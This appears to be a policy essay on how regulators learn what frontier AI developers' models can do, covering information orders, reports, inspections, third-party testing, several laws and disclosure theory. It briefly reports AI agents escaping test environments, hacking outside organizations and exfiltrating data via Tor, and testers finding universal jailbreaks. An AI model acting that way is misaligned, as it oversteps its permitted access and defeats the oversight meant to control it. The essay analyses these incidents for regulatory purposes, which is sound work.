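# How regulators learn what frontier AI developers can do when developers hold the information

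## What developers know that regulators do not, and five ways to ask

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Governments want to know what these models can do because some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a weapon, could harm people outside the company. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, so regulators would need registration and reporting rules to see how models are developed. The company finds out about these abilities first because it trains the model, runs the tests and keeps the logs. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that the regulated firm knows facts the regulator needs but doesn't have.

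The problem is much older than AI. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) explained in *Seeking Truth for Power* that a manufacturer learns about its product's risks in the ordinary course of business, from its own testing, from customer and worker complaints, and from running the process every day. An agency can seldom repeat that work at a reasonable cost. By the usual account, tobacco companies knew the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms the dangers of vinyl chloride emissions, decades before any government did.

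### The facts at issue

For models already on sale, an agency would want to know the results of the developer's own capability tests and how strong the safeguards are (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several ways round them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

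Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work whether or not it releases the model, is harder for outsiders to see than a public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that it produces none of the user reports, press coverage or competitor scrutiny that a released product does. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company may let an internal model edit experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's model can do. Charnock and colleagues list what an outsider would have to ask: how the internal model scores on relevant benchmarks, what share of the firm's internal computing it uses, how long it works without human steering, and how many changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

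Incidents, too, come to light mainly through logs that only the operator holds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident during its own testing in July 2026. AISI reports that its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor, and that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. People outside AISI had no such alarm. Developers guard their plans for the next training run still more closely because, as Charnock and colleagues note, even a breakdown of computing use could alert competitors to a new run well before release.

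Some of this reticence is legitimate, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help an attacker get past it. But Ezell and Bucknall argue in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that firms may also have incentives to conceal or distort evidence of risk, or to prevent it from being produced. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm is protecting trade secrets or hiding a hazard.

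### What a customer's test can show

An agency could try buying the product and testing it instead of asking the company. The US Food and Drug Administration did this with cigarettes in the 1990s, when its commissioner, David Kessler, wanted to prove that manufacturers were adding nicotine. According to Coglianese and colleagues, a laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, then spent weeks searching for particles of mica that might have carried the extra nicotine, but found nothing useful. Better evidence came from within the industry, including patent applications in which the companies had boasted of their control over nicotine levels.

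A customer who tries to measure an AI model's hacking ability will run into its safeguards first, and so will mostly measure refusals. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that the company sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. AISI can have the filters switched off because developers trust it as a testing partner.

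A model can also change while keeping the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Results also depend on how many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) a test allows, so failure under a low limit is weak evidence of inability. In one set of tests, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do. In its larger simulations, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would still help.

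And a customer can buy only what is for sale. Unreleased models, incidents and training plans stay out of reach however good the test.

### Five ways to ask

The first way is to request information, which can mean two things. A public request for information is a notice inviting anyone to send an agency written answers, and nobody has to reply. An information order legally requires a named firm to answer an agency's questions. The EU's AI Act uses the term "request for information" for this binding kind of demand. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request goes to a named provider and includes a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

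A mandatory report is information that a law requires a firm to file on a schedule or after a defined event. One recent kind describes a developer's safeguards for internal use of its AI models and the risks that remain. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS, provides a template for this kind of report.

In a site inspection, officials examine a firm's premises, systems, records or staff during a time-limited visit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists unannounced visits and entry to business premises among the powers of European market-surveillance authorities. A resident inspector is a government official who is assigned to one firm or plant for years and usually works there, as American nuclear inspectors do.

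Third-party access gives an evaluator from outside both the firm and the regulator access to models or internal information. Black-box access is limited to a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access includes its internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that evaluators often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. European law also allows for compulsory access, in which the European Commission appoints independent experts and demands access for them, according to the summary on its *Article 92* page. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems.

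| Way of asking | Who chooses the question | Who produces the answer | Who can check it | How old the answer is on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public request for information | The agency | Anyone who cares to reply | Nobody, beyond comparing one reply with another | Weeks or months, and the respondent decides how recent its facts are |
| Information order | The agency, for one named firm | The firm, often with its lawyers | The agency, if it holds other evidence | Days to months; longer if the firm goes to court |
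| Mandatory report | The legislature or agency, in advance | The firm | The agency, if it can see the underlying data | Up to a full reporting period, often a quarter; hours or days after an incident |
| Site inspection | The inspectors, partly on the spot | The firm's staff and records, and the inspectors' own observation | The inspectors, during the visit | Current on the day, then ageing until the next visit |
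| Resident inspector | The inspector, day by day | The firm's staff and records, and the inspector's own observation | The inspector, over months and years | Hours or days |
| Third-party access | The evaluator, usually in agreement with the firm | The evaluator | The evaluator checks the firm; the regulator has to trust the evaluator or repeat the work | Usually weeks |

An agency can combine these methods through supervision, using reports, orders and on-site officials at the same time. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, recommends this approach, which has its roots in bank oversight and gives the agency broad rights to information and discretion over what to ask and how to respond.

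The column on checking deserves the most attention. Coglianese and colleagues observe that a complete failure to answer is obvious, but an omission from a partial answer is extremely difficult to prove. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered an amnesty to chemical companies that had failed to hand over legally required studies of toxic substances, the companies produced 11,000 of them. In another of their cases, Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell the drug Oraflex, which reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States before it came off the market.

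Another weakness of orders is that the agency must already know what to ask. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator may have the power to demand code and model weights but cannot use it on an internal system it does not suspect exists.

### One question, asked five ways

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a developer's best unreleased model can break into a defended network. The question is realistic. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models began with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of its research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra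 in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Yet even honest testers can disagree about the answer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gave that model 100% on simulated network attacks but found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Much depends on what "defended" means, and a firm that wants to be evasive can choose a definition that suits it. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI's network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, one important Windows defence was off, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

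A candid developer might reply to a public notice with the model's success rate on a named test, the number of attempts and the budget for each. OpenAI went some way towards this in August 2026 without any such notice. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" ability in Astra, then unreleased, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. That level includes devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. But the post gave no scores, and news of great capability also advertises a product, unlike news of the hazards of cigarettes. An evasive developer can avoid answering without lying, by ignoring the notice or sending ten pages on how AI helps defenders. The agency then cannot tell whether the developer is hiding a strong model or has none.

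A binding order forces a firm to answer. A candid firm will hand over its test logs, including failed runs, along with the exact model version and a description of the network, while an evasive one will look for a reading of the question that lets it disclose less. Suppose its results resemble those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 94% on Irregular's network simulations and 0% on AISI's. The firm could report only the AISI result. Or it could define a defended network as one that a security team is actively monitoring, and truthfully reply that it has no evidence of success against one. The threat of a fine deters such answers only to the extent that the agency might find the missing result.

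In a quarterly report, the candid firm would include the same test results and explain what had changed since the last report. The evasive firm would write that it had assessed the risk of intrusion and found it acceptable under its own framework. Timing can also help the evasive firm withhold information. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it daily throughout February. By March the system's abilities may be quite different, but the company has had nothing to disclose if it judged each change immaterial, and the American state laws they examine require summaries rather than the underlying data.

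Inspectors on site could pick a test run from the records, question the engineer responsible and ask to watch a repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the AISI network took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so several repeats would fit into a visit of a few days. An evasive firm would use any advance notice to brief its staff, and would show inspectors only the systems they knew to ask for. It would still have to keep its records, computing bills and employees' accounts consistent with one another.

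A resident inspector might not have to ask. With a candid firm, the inspector would hear of the result at an internal meeting soon after the test. Wills expects supervisors with this kind of access to learn of jumps in capability before the developer makes them public. An evasive firm would need many employees to help keep the result out of documents and meetings for months. Regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the interests of the firms they regulate, is probably a more likely failure than such concealment. Wills also warns of capture and thinks the danger is greatest where industry can pay much higher salaries.

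Third-party access gives the most direct answer, because the evaluator runs the attack. AISI is part of a government but counts as a third party because it regulates nobody. Constantin reports that the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, ran its tests over four days in mid-November with the safeguards off, and published on 1 December. Such testing depends on the firm's candor. An evasive firm can supply an older version, leave the filters on or allow too little time, and the results will then be accurate for what was tested but not for the model the evaluator meant to assess. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that developers have withheld or limited access to information about how they built their systems. A government review before release has a similar gap. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook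 private* (2026) describes a voluntary American scheme with a reported 30-day window, but a model that the company never means to release might not enter such a review. Even twelve successes out of twelve on AISI's network could not show what a stronger model can do if OpenAI had not handed it over.

### Evidence about the five ways

Which of these ways would catch an evasive firm is partly an empirical question, and the available evidence varies widely in kind and quality. Legal texts establish what an agency may demand and what penalty a firm risks, but not whether anyone uses the power. Theory can show when silence reveals that a firm is hiding something, and when a firm does better not to run the test at all, but only if firms behave as the theory assumes. Experiments can isolate a cause, though their participants have far less at stake than an AI company. Statistical studies of pollution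 and banking cover many real reports and can detect patterns that honest reporting would be unlikely to produce, but they rarely identify who withheld what.

Case records from nuclear plants and banks document what on-site officials noticed and missed, although failures are more likely than successes to prompt an inquiry. Studies of dockets, the public files of comments submitted to agencies, can show who replied and which questions they skipped, but not what they knew. The most direct evidence about AI companies comes from audits of their disclosures, reports by outside evaluators, and tests of how much access an evaluator needs. These sources can prove that a fact came out late, or that a deeper examination found something a shallower one had missed, but they cannot show how many facts never came out.

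## What the laws allow regulators to demand

On paper, the European Union has the strongest powers to obtain information from frontier developers. California and New York mostly require developers to file their own reports, and the US federal government has relied largely on cooperation since January 2025. If a law requires only "a summary", the developer decides what to include, whereas a power to test the model lets the regulator gather information that the developer did not select.

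### Europe's powers to ask, test and restrict

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached. Under Article 55, the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which allows 2 to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm.

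The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand the documents that developers must write under the Act and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Lawyers may answer for a developer, but according to the text on the European Commission's website, the developer remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The word "incomplete" covers selective response, which means leaving out unfavourable answers or parts of answers. A developer that reports its model's failed attacks and omits the successful ones could be fined if the AI Office finds out, even if everything it wrote was true.

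Article 92 allows the AI Office to examine the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. According to the European Commission's text, the Office may do this to check compliance when the answers to its questions are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of scientific advisers. The second ground does not depend on any earlier request, so the Office could go straight to testing if it were concerned about a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* nonetheless describes the Office's powers as a sequence designed to escalate, starting with requests for information.

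In July 2026, the European Commission listed what "access" to a model can include in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*: source code, model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. These rules would make it harder for an evasive firm to slow testers down or let them reach the model only through its filters.

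The same regulation lets the Commission make a developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Without those logs, the developer can't easily find out which abilities the evaluators are testing and prepare its explanations in advance. When the Commission judges whether an outside expert is independent, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. That could reduce the number of experts who qualify, because many organizations learned to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them.

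If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93* page. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies to intentional or negligent breaches of the Act's main duties and to refusing access or giving an incomplete answer, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by withholding information.

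The Commission must give developers its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In urgent cases, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach. It can also reopen a closed case after discovering that it relied on incomplete or misleading information. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 101.

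### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office could not compel anyone to answer until 2 August 2026. Its earlier experience suggests that cooperation alone was not enough. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The larger developers were also hesitant to share a summary of training data that the Act already required.

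The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and asked about safety, security and how the companies trained their models. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly. The AI Act does not distinguish between simple and binding requests. Article 91 obliges the developer to answer, and Article 101 provides for a fine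 if it doesn't.

Further requests followed two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent binding requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The case illustrates why an agency might want an order even when a firm is cooperating, since the firm chooses what it volunteers.

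By late November the Commission was asking both companies for more information. According to a report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission wasn't sure it knew of every one.

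*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or let them slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission's stated position was that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In these two cases, at least, it had not yet used its power to evaluate a model or imposed a fine.

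Staffing may limit how quickly that changes. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people were working on AI safety, not many more than the number of companies that would receive requests in August. The Office is recruiting outside help, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts' views on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

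The European Commission has also opened channels that could expose a developer's incomplete answer. Mätzler mentions a tool for whistleblowers, and the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies can't see unreleased models, but they may notice a fault that the developer left out of its answer. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil-society groups and researchers ask the EU to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims about computing use and test results. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

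### California's incident reports and summaries

That criticism applies even more strongly to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

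A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

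A model's deception of its own developer to evade monitoring can qualify as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reporting duty might therefore not cover an agent that broke out of a test and entered another company's network without injuring anyone. When an incident does qualify, the reporting form requires only the date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

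SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The duty covers assessments the developer has carried out, so a developer that carries out fewer has less to summarize. A separate duty narrows this loophole by requiring each large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages risk from internal use.

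Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as trade secrecy and security allow, and keep the full version for five years, so a court or investigator could obtain it later. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The European ceiling for a developer with $10 billion in annual sales would be $300 million.

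Observers disagree about how much checking the law allows. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach that trusts developers to manage risks and disclose evidence but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in SB 53. The bill's text supports them on routine oversight. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the reporting provisions give it no right to inspect a model or demand the test data behind a summary. Verification is more plausible once someone suspects a violation. California's attorney general has general powers to subpoena records, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. If no employee came forward, an evasive summary could go unchallenged for years.

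### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's SB 53 in most respects. Its ordinary deadline for incident reports is shorter, at 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. Kwon and Casper see this as an advantage over California, which has no register of the developers it regulates. But the New York law lacks California's protections for whistleblowers and, like SB 53, requires only summaries of internal risk. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

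Unlike these two laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit by a third party, starting in 2028. An auditor could read the test logs behind a developer's summary and see what the summary left out. How much this improves on self-reporting will depend on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor can examine internal models as well as paperwork.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closest to allowing conventional site inspections. When the Ministry of Science and ICT discovers or suspects certain breaches, or receives a complaint, it can demand materials and send officials to a company's premises to examine records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. The Act's safety duties for the most powerful models apply to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's law.

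Korea's fines are tiny by comparison. Defying a corrective order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A fine that small would hardly matter to a frontier developer, though the publicity or the effect on its relations with the ministry might. Inspections also require a suspicion or complaint, so they are better suited to following up a known problem than to discovering an unknown model.

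### Federal practice in the United States

For a little over a year, the US government also had a reporting requirement for AI developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses.

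The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the model and cluster reports quarterly and to let officials send follow-up questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The department never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the proposed reporting system.

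Voluntary testing outlasted it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, access to major new models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Such agreements can give testers deep access. Both companies, for example, shared non-public versions of their safeguards. But a company breaks no law if it withholds a model from this testing or from the voluntary pre-release review that Fortune described.

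The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, can order companies to answer written questions about their business and practices without first suspecting them of a violation. This power comes from Section 6(b) of the law that created the agency. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud-computing companies. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions and how the companies test them for harm to children.

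Those orders show that the FTC can demand information about a frontier developer's internal testing, but neither set concerned dangerous abilities such as hacking. The FTC would need to connect questions about those abilities to its responsibilities and have technical staff to judge the answers. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires White House approval before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more companies. This requirement matters less for frontier AI than for most industries because few companies are at the frontier.

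| Instrument | Trigger | What the firm must provide | How officials can check it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | A request from the Commission | Documents required by the Act and other information needed to judge compliance | Complaints, whistleblowers and, if the answers are insufficient, a test of the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
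| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model, up to the level employees have | Officials or appointed experts run their own tests | Same as Article 91 |
| California SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | A short report within 15 days, or notice within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No routine inspection; the attorney general can investigate | Up to $1 million per violation |
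| California SB 53, internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Same as for incidents | Same as for incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Starting work on a frontier model in the state; each quarter; an incident | A disclosure statement, risk summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | No independent mechanism, according to Kwon and Casper | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
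| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A suspected breach or a complaint | Materials and records | Officials can visit the premises | Up to 30 million won for defying a corrective order |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | Training above 10^26 operations, or a very large computing cluster | Training plans, security measures and red-team results | Follow-up questions under a rule that never took effect | Criminal penalties under the Defense Production Act |
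| US voluntary testing agreements | The developer's consent | Models, before and after release | Government testers run their own tests | None |
| FTC 6(b) order | An order to a named company | Written answers and documents | Comparison with other companies' answers; a court can enforce the order | Daily fines for not replying; prosecution for false answers |

### Proposals before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government more ways to learn what frontier models can do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that none had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, so the reports to California and New York would continue.

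The proposed laws differ in when an official would first see evidence of what a model can do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers would then have a commercial reason to answer questions fully, since an unanswered question could delay the release, but they would have no such reason for a model they didn't plan to release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal use directly, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on evaluations without setting binding federal safety standards.

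Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The government would therefore need strong evidence, but much of it would come from evaluators whom no agency had vetted. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

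### When an agency needs the facts before it can ask for them

A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company, then demands information, and then decides whether the company has complied. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for internal AI systems. Whether a law applies may depend on how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and how staff are using it, but the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

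The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights on request. But the department would first have to know which company to ask. The bill bans deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover internal use. A developer could run a powerful internal system for years, in breach of its other duties under the bill, and officials might learn of it only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

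The European inquiries raise a similar problem, even though the Commission knows which companies to ask. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act exempts some research and testing, and Stanciuc reports that in October legal experts doubted whether it covered the two summer incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

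Kwon and Casper read the research exemptions narrowly. One exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which in their view should not include using AI to speed up the development of commercial models. Another exempts testing before a model goes on sale or into service. They also cite the Act's preamble, under which a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act probably applies to a model that engineers rely on for daily work, but may not apply to one that has only run in tests.

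To tell these apart, the Commission would need to know who was using the model, for what, and since when. The developer's logs would show this, but the developer could argue that the Commission has no right to them. OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the requests they received, so this dispute is hypothetical for now. Europe's code of practice requires detailed reports on a model's abilities and test results when the model goes on the market. But for an internal model, even one the Act covers, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety processes.

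Legislators can partly solve this circular problem by requiring companies to come forward. New York requires developers to file a disclosure statement, and Europe requires them to give notice within two weeks when a model crosses the computing threshold. A company that stays silent then commits a violation that is fairly easy to define, although someone still has to discover it. New York's statement identifies the company but doesn't reveal which internal systems it runs or how capable they are. Neither New York nor California defines the "extensive" internal use that should prompt a developer to review its risk assessments, so each developer can decide when experimenting has turned into regular use.

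A law can also base the power to demand information on something outsiders can observe. The 2023 executive order did this by requiring reports on computing clusters, since a large data center is much harder to hide than a training run. The FTC's authority rests on a company doing business, so the FTC can question a developer without first proving anything about its models. The supervision that Wills proposes would extend this principle to frontier AI. The supervising agency's rights would cover the whole company, so the agency could ask what internal systems exist before it knew enough to ask about any one of them.

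## Theory of when a firm tells, hides or avoids finding out

A regulator's legal right to ask questions does not determine how a firm will answer. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out when people will share private information, withhold it or avoid learning it in the first place. Most of them wrote about shoppers or shareholders, but a regulator faces much the same problem because it has to make decisions based on what a firm tells it or leaves out. Nobody has joined the results into a single theory. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, surveyed the accounting branch and found "no central paradigm", only many simplified models that each deal with a small part of the problem. The results are easiest to follow by starting with the case in which firms hide nothing.

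### Why silence can give a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose closed box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or something vague, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and hold the seller to the claim. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

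Economists call this unravelling. Suppose an agency scores the safety of AI models from 0 to 1 and initially thinks every score equally likely. If it assumed that silent developers had the average score of 0.5, every developer above 0.5 would publish its result. The remaining developers would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. The average would then fall to 0.125, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing. Paul Milgrom developed a game-theoretic version of the argument at about the same time.

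Grossman distinguishes laws against lying from laws that require disclosure. If unravelling works, a law against lying is enough. An agency could publish a notice, punish false replies and treat every developer that did not reply as dangerous. It would not need orders, scheduled reports or inspectors. The argument does not depend on competition or on past dealings with the firm, so in principle it applies to a single developer with a new kind of product.

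But it does depend on the agency acting on its inference. This is harder for a regulator than for a shopper, who can pay less for an unlabelled box without giving a reason. An agency that wants to restrict a model may have to convince a court, and a developer's failure to answer a voluntary notice would be poor evidence. Experiments can test whether people draw the inference at all.

The argument also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as good news. A developer may want customers to believe that its model is excellent at finding security flaws and regulators to believe that it could never break into a network. The same test result can help with one audience and hurt with the other, which makes the developer's silence harder to interpret.

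### A firm that may have no evidence

Managers sometimes withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that they can do this because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who knows nothing. Similarly, a regulator that doesn't know whether a developer has tested its model can't tell whether the developer is hiding results or has none.

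Suppose that safety scores still range from 0 to 1, all equally likely, but a developer has evidence of its score only with probability q. A developer with evidence can prove its score, but a developer without evidence cannot prove that it has none. If the agency assigns a score of t to a developer that stays silent, a developer with evidence will publish a score above t and hide a score below it.

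The agency therefore hears nothing from two groups. Developers without evidence make up a share 1−q of the total, and their average score is 0.5. Developers hiding a score below t make up a share q·t, and their average is t/2. The agency's guess is correct only if t equals the average of everyone who is silent:

t = [(1−q)·½ + q·t·(t/2)] / [(1−q) + q·t]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

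q·t²/2 + (1−q)·t − (1−q)/2 = 0.

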